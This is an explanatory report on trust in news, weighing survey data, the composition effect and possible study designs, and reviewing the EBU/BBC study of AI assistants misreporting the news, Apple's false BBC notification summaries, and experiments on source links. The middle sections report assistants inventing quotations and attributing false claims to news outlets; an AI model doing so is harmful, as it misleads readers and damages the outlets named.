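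In the survey, 64% of respondents chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Most people who moved from search to an assistant therefore probably didn't leave because of bad results. A search engine that improved its ordinary results might win few of them back, and it could keep losing clicks to its own summaries.

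## What yearly surveys of trust in news can and cannot show

In yearly surveys, people report whether they trust the news, whereas traffic and subscription figures only show where they go for information. In early 2026, 37% of people across 48 markets (mostly countries) told the Reuters Institute, which runs the best-known of these surveys, that they trust most news most of the time. This was the lowest share since the series began in 2015. The result is weak evidence that AI content reduces trust, because surveys of Americans later in the year found trust rising, and none of these surveys measured how much AI content people had seen.

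### Two long series

The 37% comes from Egan, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Report 2026*, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 97,000 adults online, about 2,000 in each market. Trust was down from 40% in 2025, while concern about fake news rose 4 points to 62%. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

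Gallup, an American polling company, has a longer series for the United States. It asks how much people trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Between 68% and 72% did so in the 1970s, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). The share was 53% in 1997, 40% in 2020 and 28% in September 2025. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports the results of the next poll, which Gallup ran from 1 to 17 September 2026.

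| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 28% | 33% |
| Republicans | 8% | 22% |
| Independents | 27% | 31% |
| Democrats | 51% | 50% |

Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults in 2025, with a margin of error of ±4 points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025). If the 2026 sample was similar, the margin for a change between the two years is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the overall rise of 5 points could be chance. The 14-point rise among Republicans is too large to be chance, because even with only 300 Republicans in each poll, the margin for a change would be about 7 points.

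*U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026), Gallup's own account of the poll, also attributes the overall rise mainly to Republicans. A rough calculation supports this. If 27% of adults are Republicans, 27% Democrats and 45% independents, the party figures reproduce both totals, and Republicans account for nearly 4 of the 5 points. A change in who calls themselves a Republican is unlikely to explain the rise in Republicans' trust from 8% to 22%. If distrustful people leaving the party were the only cause, nearly two thirds of its supporters would have had to leave.

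### Why American surveys moved in opposite directions

In the Reuters Institute's American data, by contrast, most national outlets had lower trust scores in 2026 than in 2025, and trust in local television news fell from 59% to 56%, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026). YouGov (2026) found a decline even among Republicans, whose average net trust in the outlets it asked about (the share who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy) fell from −1 to −6.

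The timing of the surveys could explain much of this. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) gives the share of Americans with "a lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations, and that share has changed direction several times:

| | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
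| All adults | 59% | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 40% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 78% | 81% | 69% | 73% |

The Reuters Institute surveys people early in the year and Gallup in September. Trust was high in March 2025, had dropped by September and had partly recovered by September 2026. Comparing early 2025 with early 2026 would therefore probably have shown a fall, while comparing the two Septembers would have shown a rise. Pew Research Center has no reading from early 2026, so this assumes that the recovery was gradual. Pew also found that confidence in journalists fell within two months, from 47% in October 2025 to 43% in December, and from 69% to 61% among Democrats.

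Timing can't explain why Gallup found a large rise among Republicans and nothing among Democrats, while Pew found modest rises in both parties. Pew's result for the whole public is firmer, because it surveyed 5,193 people. But the questions differ as well, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal, as these results from 2026 show:

| Survey of Americans | Subject of the question | Answers counted as trust | Share |
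|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June | Television news | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 14% |
| Gallup, June | Newspapers | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 17% |
| AP-NORC/USAFacts, July–August | National television news | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust | 22% |
| Gallup, September | Mass media | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust | 33% |
| Pew, September | National news organisations | "A lot of" or "some" trust | 62% |

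The June figures come from Gallup (2026). Another 35% of respondents had "some" confidence in newspapers, so if Gallup had counted them, as Pew does, it would have reported 52% instead of 17%. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) makes the same point about the AP-NORC poll, in which no more than 27% of people strongly trusted any one source, but majorities had at least moderate trust in most of the mainstream news sources. Much of the apparent crisis therefore depends on how pollsters count people in the middle, who are also the most likely to cross the cutoff for being counted as trusting from one year to the next.

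People also have to decide what "the mass media" means. A Republican who thinks of Fox News will answer differently from one who thinks of CNN, and either might answer differently when the political news changes. YouGov avoids the ambiguity by naming outlets, but its average then depends on which ones it lists.

Some of the largest changes in trust probably have little to do with AI. YouGov found that net trust among Democrats fell by 32 points for CBS and by 24 points for MS NOW. CBS News got a new owner and a new editor-in-chief in 2025. MS NOW is the new name of the cable channel MSNBC, so some viewers may not have recognised it.

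### The composition effect

Egan and colleagues suggest that a composition effect explains the worldwide fall. Only 22% of people trust news on social media, and 20% trust news from AI chatbots. As more news reaches people through these channels, trust in "most news" will fall, even if trust in each channel stays the same. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an article for investigative journalists about the Reuters survey, predicts that trust will drop further for this reason. It describes social media and chatbots as "less-trustworthy", but the survey shows only that people trust them less.

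Suppose that 45% of people trust established news and 22% trust news on platforms, and that people answer the general question by averaging over the news they see. If a share *p* of that news comes from platforms,

average trust = 45 × (1 − *p*) + 22 × *p* = 45 − 23 × *p*.

When *p* rises from 30% to 40%, average trust falls from 38.1% to 35.8%. The fall equals the gap between the two levels of trust multiplied by the change in *p*, or 23 × 0.10 = 2.3 points.

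The same formula can test the explanation. For average trust to fall by 3 points, as it did worldwide, the platform share would have to rise by 13 points in a year. That is a large rise, but the assumptions are rough and some of the 3 points may be noise. The fall in the Philippines is harder to explain this way. Trust there dropped from 38% to 28%, the steepest decline in any market, according to VERA Files (2026). On the same assumptions, the platform share would have to rise by 43 points in one year, from about 30% to 74%. Even if the gap in trust were twice as wide, the share would have to rise by 22 points.

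Sampling error is also too small to explain the Filipino result. Each survey had about 2,000 people, so the margin of error for a change is about 3 points. VERA Files describes deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media, and a continuing move to social media, video, creators and AI tools. If the platform share did rise by 10 points, that would explain about 2 points of the fall. To account for the other 8, many people must have come to trust the same kinds of news less.

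Chatbots can explain even less of the worldwide fall. The University of Oxford reports that the share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10%. Even if those extra three people in every hundred gave up all other news, trust would fall by only 0.03 × (45 − 20) = 0.75 points. Most people who try a chatbot keep their other sources, so the true effect should be much smaller. In a Gallup poll that Radcliffe and Burton cite, 2% of Americans named chatbots among their top three news sources. The share who trust chatbots is presumably also higher than 20% among people who use them for news, which would shrink the effect further.

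Trust in the newer channels can also change. In the AP-NORC poll, 16% of Americans thought chatbots' information was always or often factual, up from 8% in 2024. If this rise continues, the gap will narrow, and a growing share of news from chatbots will lower average trust by less.

Age is a further problem for the explanation. Pew found that 60% of Americans under 30 trust information from national news organisations and 52% trust information from social media sites. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 70% and 25%. So if a tenth of people's news moved from national outlets to social media, average trust would fall by 4.5 points among the oldest group but by only 0.8 points among the youngest. Yet people aged 55 and over are the one group in the Reuters survey that has not moved away from television and news sites since 2021. The people who are changing their habits are therefore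 mostly those whose average should change least. (Pew asked about information in general, and only in the United States, so the comparison is loose.)

The calculation also assumes that people average over everything they see. The students who monitored several gauges at once seem to have done something like this, but survey respondents may just think of the last story that annoyed them. The composition effect is probably real, and it explains a slow decline over many years better than a sudden drop in a single year.

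### Why individual outlets can keep their readers' trust

Jim Egan, the lead author of the Reuters survey, says that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. The composition effect could explain why trust in news overall is falling even so. But it is too small to explain the decline in the Philippines, so there must also be another reason why people can trust news in general less while still trusting the providers they know.

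People may use different evidence to answer general and specific questions. Gallup's June survey found that only 9% of Americans have much confidence in Congress, yet voters usually re-elect their own representatives. They judge Congress by what they hear about it and their representative by what they know of that person. Similarly, someone might judge "the news" by talk of fake content and a familiar newspaper by years of reading it. Altay and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because people who saw more false headlines trusted the news less but rated the individual headlines no differently. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment fits it less well, because a quiz about fake pictures slightly lowered trust in every outlet, including the one its readers knew best.

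Averages can also hide changes. If an outlet lost 10 points of trust among Democrats and gained 10 among Republicans, its overall score would barely move, even though many people had changed their minds. Trust in individual outlets may be steadier than trust in news, but the American results show that outlets' scores do fall, sometimes by a lot.

### Why these surveys cannot isolate AI content

The Reuters and Gallup surveys are repeated cross-sections, which means pollsters question a new sample of people each time. This is a good way to estimate how many people trust the news in a given year, but it doesn't reveal much about why the number changed.

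To blame AI content, a researcher would need to know how trust would have changed without it. The surveys offer no such comparison, because AI content has spread almost everywhere at once and they don't record how much of it each person saw. Anything else that has grown since 2022 would line up with the decline just as well. The long series also gives reason for doubt. By 2020, two years before ChatGPT, about 70% of the fall in Gallup's series between the 1970s and 2025 had already happened. In Pew's surveys, 58% of Americans trusted national news organisations in June 2021 and 62% did in September 2026, although AI text had spread across the web in the meantime. (Pew has changed the wording of its question over the years, so small differences mean little.)

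The rise in trust doesn't show that AI content is harmless, since trust might have risen further without it. But if AI content were the main influence on trust, it would be hard to explain why, in Gallup's poll, trust rose steeply among Republicans and not at all among Democrats, who use the same internet.

Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of AI content on trust. Some countries have more AI content than others, but they also differ in their politics, press freedom and use of social media, each of which can change trust, and 48 markets are too few to separate so many causes. Visokay and colleagues found more AI content on pages in other languages than on English ones, but the web pages in a language are not the same as the pages its speakers read.

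Yearly surveys that draw a new sample each time also show only net changes. The rise in trust from 28% to 33% in Gallup's surveys could mean that 5% of Americans gained trust and nobody lost it, or that 20% gained it and 15% lost it. In the second case, AI content could have damaged many people's trust while something else restored other people's.

Asking people directly about AI doesn't solve the problem either. When Gallup asked what a news organisation could do to increase trust in content made with AI's help, 39% of Americans said their trust would be lower whatever it did, according to Radcliffe and Burton. Respondents were predicting how they would react if they knew AI was involved. Most readers don't know which articles involved AI, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

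### Following the same people

In a panel study, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can see whose trust changed and compare the changes with what each person read. Like the before-and-after comparison of visits to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, this removes the influence of stable differences between people, such as a lifelong suspicion of journalists.

*Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues, 2020), which predates generative AI, surveyed Americans before and after the 2018 midterm elections and combined their answers with records of their web browsing. People who had visited fake news sites came to trust the mainstream media less than similar people who had not, whichever party they supported. Among moderates and conservatives, visiting these sites was also associated with more trust in political institutions. Republicans controlled the federal government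 at the time, and most of the fake news these participants read leaned to the right.

People seem to have adopted the outlook of what they read, which praised one side and attacked the press, rather than losing trust in everything. The study is therefore a poor guide to the effects of most AI slop, which doesn't attack journalists. A recipe site full of AI text might make people doubt recipe sites, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt a newspaper.

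The study also can't establish that the fake news caused the loss of trust, because participants chose what to read. A person who became disillusioned with the media in October could have looked for alternatives and then reported less trust in November. Controlling for trust in the first survey doesn't account for a change that began after that survey.

For *A Downward Spiral?* (2022), Valenzuela, Halpern and Araneda surveyed the same Chileans three times between 2017 and 2019. People who believed more dubious claims tended to trust the news less later, and people who trusted the news less tended to believe more dubious claims later. This suggests that each influences the other, but both links were weak, and the researchers concluded that misinformation damages trust in the news less than people had feared.

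Researchers can learn more about causes by changing what some participants read. In *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) paid randomly chosen members of an American panel to make either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost their browser's homepage and to follow it on social media. This had little detectable effect on political opinions, but both groups trusted the mainstream media less up to a year later. Because the researchers assigned the homepages at random, earlier disillusionment can't explain the difference.

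That result suggests that changing what people read every day can have a slow effect that a one-off experiment would miss. The quiz in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had no detectable effect on attitudes after a year, but it took only four minutes. People see AI slop every day, as they do a homepage. However, Guess and colleagues gave people professional news with a political slant rather than low-quality content, so their study shows what this kind of experiment can detect but doesn't measure the effect of AI slop.

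Pew already has some of the data that a study of AI content would need. Everyone in its September 2026 survey belongs to its American Trends Panel, whose members answer many surveys over the years. Pew's published analysis compares the share of people who trust news each year, but the same data could show how many people gained or lost trust and whether they had changed where they get their news. That would directly test the composition effect. If that effect were the whole explanation, people who kept the same sources would report the same trust as before.

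### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could isolate the effect of AI content by combining a panel with random assignment. Participants would agree to install a browser extension that recorded the pages and posts they saw and ran an AI detector on them. For a randomly chosen half, the extension would also hide any that looked like AI slop. Removing slop is easier to justify than adding it, and it leaves the other half's internet unchanged.

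After several months, the researchers would compare how trust had changed in the two groups. If *T* is the average change in trust and *E* the average number of slop items seen each day, then

effect of one item a day = (*T* with slop hidden − *T* with slop shown) ÷ (*E* with slop hidden − *E* with slop shown).

A negative result would mean that seeing slop reduces trust. For example, suppose trust rose by 1 point in the group whose extension hid slop and stayed the same in the other group. If the extension hid five items a day, the estimated effect of seeing one more item a day would be (1 − 0) ÷ (−5) = −0.2 points. This assumes that the extension affects trust only by hiding slop, so both groups would need the same extension and the same explanation of the study.

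The questions would have to cover more than "the news". Participants should rate the outlets they use and judge some true and false items, and researchers should record what they go on to read or pay for. Fact-checkers would also have to measure how often the sources were right, with and without the low-quality AI content, to show whether participants had adjusted their trust appropriately or become too distrustful.

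The study would need to be large. Suppose 37% of people trust the news and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. They would need about 9,100 people in each group if they asked only at the end. Also asking the same people at the start would remove much of the variation between them, so about 4,700 in each group would be enough if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7. A large polling company could run a study of that size, but few people agree to share their browsing records, and those who do may be unusually trusting.

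A cheaper alternative is to study outlets that began publishing AI text at different times. For example, researchers could use a detector to date the change at each local newspaper, then compare how trust shifted among its regular readers and among readers of similar papers that had not yet changed. This would test the case that matters most to publishers, a trusted source whose quality declines. But a paper that turns to AI has often cut its staff as well, so readers might be reacting to the loss of reporters.

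Neither design would measure the whole effect. A browser extension can't easily filter phone apps, where people watch much of their video. People who never see any slop still hear about it from friends and journalists, which may also lower their trust. Both groups hear about it this way, so comparing them can't measure that effect.

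## AI assistants that misreport the news, and who is blamed

A news outlet can also lose trust through mistakes it did not make. If an AI assistant misstates a story and names the outlet as its source, a reader may be unable to tell which of the two made the mistake. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study of how often assistants misreport the news. The BBC also published a survey of whom people in the United Kingdom hold responsible for these errors.

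### How journalists rated the answers

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs and how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each broadcaster asked them in its own language and told the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

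Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the answer kept opinion separate from fact, whether the assistant had added opinions to the outlet's reporting, and whether a non-expert would get enough context. On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues.

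At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

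Gemini accounts for much of this. Without it, about 34% of answers would have any significant issue, and about 18% would have a sourcing issue. Accuracy was similar across the four assistants, with serious faults in 18% to 22% of answers, so sourcing problems were no more common than accuracy problems for the other three.

Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had serious problems with those quotations. Perplexity seems to have invented two quotations about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham while citing BBC articles. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with a joke from a satirical Radio France programme, which it presented as fact and attributed to the broadcaster.

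The 45% is not the share of answers that were false. An answer with every fact right and a link to the wrong page could count towards it. The 20% for accuracy is closer to an error rate, though one bad sentence could be enough to mark down an otherwise correct answer. There is also no human baseline, because nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles in the same way. The raters' employers have an interest in the result too. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) describes the EBU using these figures to argue for enforceable rules on AI companies. (The published examples are specific enough for anyone to check, which helps.)

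The risk depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts. Someone who mostly asks about settled facts could reasonably trust the same assistant much more than someone who uses it to follow breaking news.

Asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting also makes the test unlike ordinary use. *AI's got news for you* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR (the Institute for Public Policy Research), found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC in the answers to news questions it reviewed. An assistant that never cites the BBC can't damage its reputation by misquoting it, although it also sends the BBC no readers. The EBU study therefore shows how well assistants handle a broadcaster's work when they use it, but not how often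 the public sees that broadcaster misquoted.

### Whether newer models do better

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024, so it could compare its own results six months apart.

| Share of answers to the BBC with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Sourcing, Gemini only | about 47% | 47% |
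| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is probably real, because the fall was 14 percentage points and the margin of error for a change is about 8, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The 6-point fall in accuracy faults could be chance. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, which is unsurprising because it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

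Nobody seems to have repeated the full study in 2026. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, a German broadcaster that took part, says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television was still reporting the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old models by now, so quoting 45% as the current fault rate would be a mistake.

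Newer tests of other kinds have had mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. On the 22 questions it analysed, many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, the same weakness that had led assistants to name the wrong pope. They also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it.

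In tests with deliberate falsehoods, chatbots seem to have got worse and then improved. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots' rate of false information nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, during which they stopped declining to answer, according to the EBU. In August 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The summaries' poorer results matter for trust because more people see the summaries. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, 57% had seen an AI answer in a search engine in the past week, according to Simon.

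The results of these tests can't be compared with the 45% figure because the questions and standards differ. But they suggest that an assistant's accuracy on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

### Whom people blame

BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports on a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults and workshops with 36 more, both run by the polling company Ipsos. Everyone in the survey saw a real AI news summary that contained one of four kinds of error. Half also saw a notice that journalists had checked the summary and found errors of that kind.

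How many people blame the news outlet depends heavily on the question. When Ipsos asked who should ensure that AI answers are accurate, 36% named AI providers, 31% the government or regulators, and 23% news providers. When it asked who was at fault for an error, 20% put a high degree of fault on the technology, 18% on the company behind it and 13% on the news provider. But 35% agreed "instinctively" (Ipsos timed the answers to pick out quick ones) that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. That statement mentions no other responsible party, so the result probably overstates how many people blame the outlet. On the other two questions, some people held outlets responsible, but fewer than held AI companies responsible.

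Who people blame also seems to depend on the kind of error. People in the workshops tended to blame the AI tool for a wrong date, but they put more of the blame on the outlet if the mistake changed the meaning of a story, for example by presenting an opinion as a fact. One woman, shown a summary with a sourcing error that listed the BBC, asked "what's the BBC doing involved in this?"

It is less clear how far trust in the outlet falls. The foreword to the EBU study reports that 42% of adults say they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Ipsos's own account of the survey omits this figure, and neither document shows how much less they would trust it. Someone who would trust the BBC slightly less is counted the same as someone who would never believe it again.

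There is also good reason to doubt people's predictions about their own trust. In the same survey, 84% predicted that a wrong fact in an AI summary would greatly affect how far they trusted it. Yet when Ipsos told people that the summary in front of them contained errors, the share who quickly rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was only 11 percentage points higher. The questions differ, and people can lose some trust without rejecting the statement, but the gap between 84% and 11 points is wide. People in the workshops also said they would check more carefully in future, but some went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar outlets.

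All of these are reactions to errors that someone else had found and described. An assistant's answer doesn't come with a notice that journalists have found it wrong. Without one, many people would presumably have missed the errors, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did when they got no feedback. The survey therefore gives some evidence about what happens after a well-publicised mistake, but little about the ordinary case, in which the reader believes the false statement and doesn't lose trust in anyone.

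### When blaming the outlet makes sense

Blaming the outlet is not always unreasonable, because outlets make mistakes too. Suppose that a share *b* of an outlet's stories is wrong, that the assistant passes those errors on, and that it misstates a share *m* of the correct stories. If a reader learns that an answer is wrong, the chance that the outlet was at fault is

*b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*).

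If an outlet is wrong in 2% of its stories and an assistant misstates 20% of the rest, the chance that the outlet caused a given error in the assistant's answers is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20), or about 9%. A reader who knew these rates would blame the assistant and hardly change their opinion of the outlet. But a reader who thought the assistant misstated only 1% of the outlet's correct stories would put the chance at about 67%.

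So people who trust AI assistants too much can come to distrust the news unfairly. The more reliable they think an assistant is, the more sense it makes for them to blame the outlet for an error. This already seems to be a problem, since just over a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, told Ipsos that they trust AI to produce accurate summaries. One man in the workshops said he expects mistakes from people but expects AI to be right "no matter what".

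Trust in a news source can also carry over to AI answers that draw on it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, conducted for a publishers' association. When people completely trusted the source behind an AI answer, trust in the answer was over 90%. It was about 25% when they were neutral about the source and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Reeves concludes that respected publishers lend their credibility to AI products. That is plausible, but the figures are a correlation, and some people may be more trusting of everything. Publishers also have a financial interest in this conclusion, because they would like AI companies to pay for that credibility.

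### Apple's false alerts

The best-known case of an AI system misreporting a story under a news outlet's name involved notification summaries rather than a chatbot. In December 2024, Apple began offering British iPhone users AI summaries of their notifications. One summary of several BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest for the killing of an American health insurance executive, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The same summary covered two other stories correctly.

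The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on the company to withdraw the feature. More false summaries of BBC alerts appeared in early January 2025, including one that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, before he had played the final, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. Ten days later, it suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline.

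These alerts gave readers even less chance to assign blame correctly than a chatbot does. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the news at least knows that ChatGPT wrote the answer. The false summaries appeared beside the BBC's logo, with only a small symbol to show that Apple's software had written them. A reader who missed the symbol would not know that anyone had altered the story, so they would set *m* at zero in the formula and put all the blame on the BBC.

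Nobody seems to have measured whether the BBC lost any trust. Any loss would be hard to detect in national surveys, because each phone wrote its own summaries and perhaps few people saw the false ones. Many more read about them in news reports, which blamed Apple and may even have made the BBC look careful by comparison. Only recent iPhones could run the feature, so the BBC could have run a better test by comparing how people used its app on those phones and on slightly older ones, before and after the false alerts. The episode shows that AI summaries can misrepresent an outlet to its own readers, but until somebody publishes a comparison like that, we won't know whether those readers blamed the outlet.

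### Why chatbot users trust chatbots more than other people do

Most people who use assistants say they trust them. In the nine-country survey, 75% of people who asked AI factual questions said they trusted its answers, as did 76% of those who asked for advice and 72% of those who asked for news. Few in any group said they distrusted it.

The public as a whole is much warier: only 20% of respondents to the yearly *Digital News Report* trust news from chatbots. A chapter of that report, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. The 44% is far below the 72%, which also describes users, but the surveys covered different countries and probably worded the question differently. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

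The 20% is mostly the opinion of people who don't use chatbots for news. About 10% of respondents do so in a given week, and 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 comes to 19.7%. For every 1,000 people, that gives roughly this picture:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

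Using chatbots may make people trust them, but the table would also fit if people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to use them. Of the 197 people who trust chatbots, 44 (22%) use them for news, compared with 56 (7%) of the other 803. If people who already trusted chatbots were three times as likely to start using them for news, the whole gap in trust between users (44%) and non-users (17%) would appear without anyone changing their mind.

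People who stop using chatbots could widen the gap further. Someone who tries a chatbot, finds an invented quotation and gives up will appear in the survey as a distrustful non-user, so the remaining users will look more satisfied than the whole group that ever tried one. Differences between countries probably widen the gap too, since the Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots more for news in countries where trust in them is higher. Pooling these countries makes users look more trusting than non-users, even if the two groups feel the same within each country.

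Experience may well raise trust too, because an assistant that answers most questions well gives people a reason to trust it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a panel study that also followed people who stopped using chatbots.

Simon argues that trust is not central to why people use AI. Far more people said they use it because it is quick and easy (64%) or because they can ask in ordinary language and get a reply (56%) than because it is more reliable (21%). This seems to conflict with the *Digital News Report*, which found a close link between trust and use. The Reuters Institute takes that link as a sign that trust affects whether people use chatbots for news at all. Both can be true if people need a certain amount of trust before they will use an assistant, and then choose it over the alternatives because it is quick. People who didn't choose greater reliability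 don't necessarily think AI is unreliable. Respondents could give several reasons, and someone who considers an assistant exactly as reliable as a newspaper would have no reason to include greater reliability among them.

Comparing the 75% who trust AI's factual answers with the 45% of answers that were faulty in the EBU study does not show that users are under-reacting, because one is a share of people and the other a share of answers. If an assistant gets nine out of ten factual questions right, all its users could reasonably say that they trust it. The EBU's questions were also about current affairs, whereas people ask assistants about everything from history to cooking, and even in the EBU study the plainest factual questions caused the fewest problems.

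The surveys could show under-reaction only if they also recorded whether the assistants had become worse at the things these users ask about, and the BBC's comparison suggests that assistants were getting better at news. If users' trust rose in the same period, some of the rise may have been users adjusting to that improvement. Users may also trust assistants because they have never noticed the mistakes, and a survey of trust would give the same results in either case.

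## Source links and stated confidence in AI answers

A company can change how much people trust an AI answer without changing the answer itself, by adding source links, a confidence rating or the share of users who found the answer helpful. These features help people if they make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in several experiments they changed trust without doing so.

### Links that raise trust even when they don't work

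*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested several features of AI search answers, including source links, on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Aral and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that links raise trust even when they are incorrect or invented.

Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, and only the presentation differed. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

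| Version of the answer | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | No links | +0.09 |
| One link broken or irrelevant | All links valid | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | No highlighting | −0.16 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted | Both kinds highlighted | −0.34 |
| Few users found it helpful | Most users found it helpful | −0.21 |
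| Explanation of how AI search works | No explanation | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | Presented as an AI answer | +0.04 (could be chance) |

The result for bad links is easy to overstate. Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, so a reader who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. Few readers can have opened the bad link, since adding links led to only about one extra click for every three answers.

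The text of the answers also stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether links make people believe false statements. Links also raised trust in the one answer that contained an error, though. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI had included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and had cited an article about fighting deflation.

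The evidence for the effect of links is weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral also reshuffled the groups at random many times to see how often chance would produce such a difference, the p-value for links rose from below 0.001 to 0.03. Their finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search was not statistically significant in this test (p = 0.27), although people were still less willing to share the AI answers.

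Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low certainty. The regression results suggest something narrower. If each version appeared on about half of the pages, highlighting only the uncertain statements lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while highlighting both kinds left it almost unchanged. (The researchers chose the highlights themselves, based on what they found online, so the colours did not show the model's own confidence.)

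The helpfulness figures were made up, drawn at random from 65% to 95% in one version and from 5% to 35% in the other. By the same calculation, a high figure raised trust in an answer by about 0.12 points, at least as much as links to its sources did.

### How seldom people check

Bad links raise trust less when people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but random ones raised it less than valid ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

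Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). Random citations therefore seem to lose their advantage when people check them, though the people who checked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

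People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verify answers some of the time. Both results could be true, because 42% of Ding and colleagues' participants who saw citations checked at least one, and someone who checks one answer in ten does verify answers some of the time.

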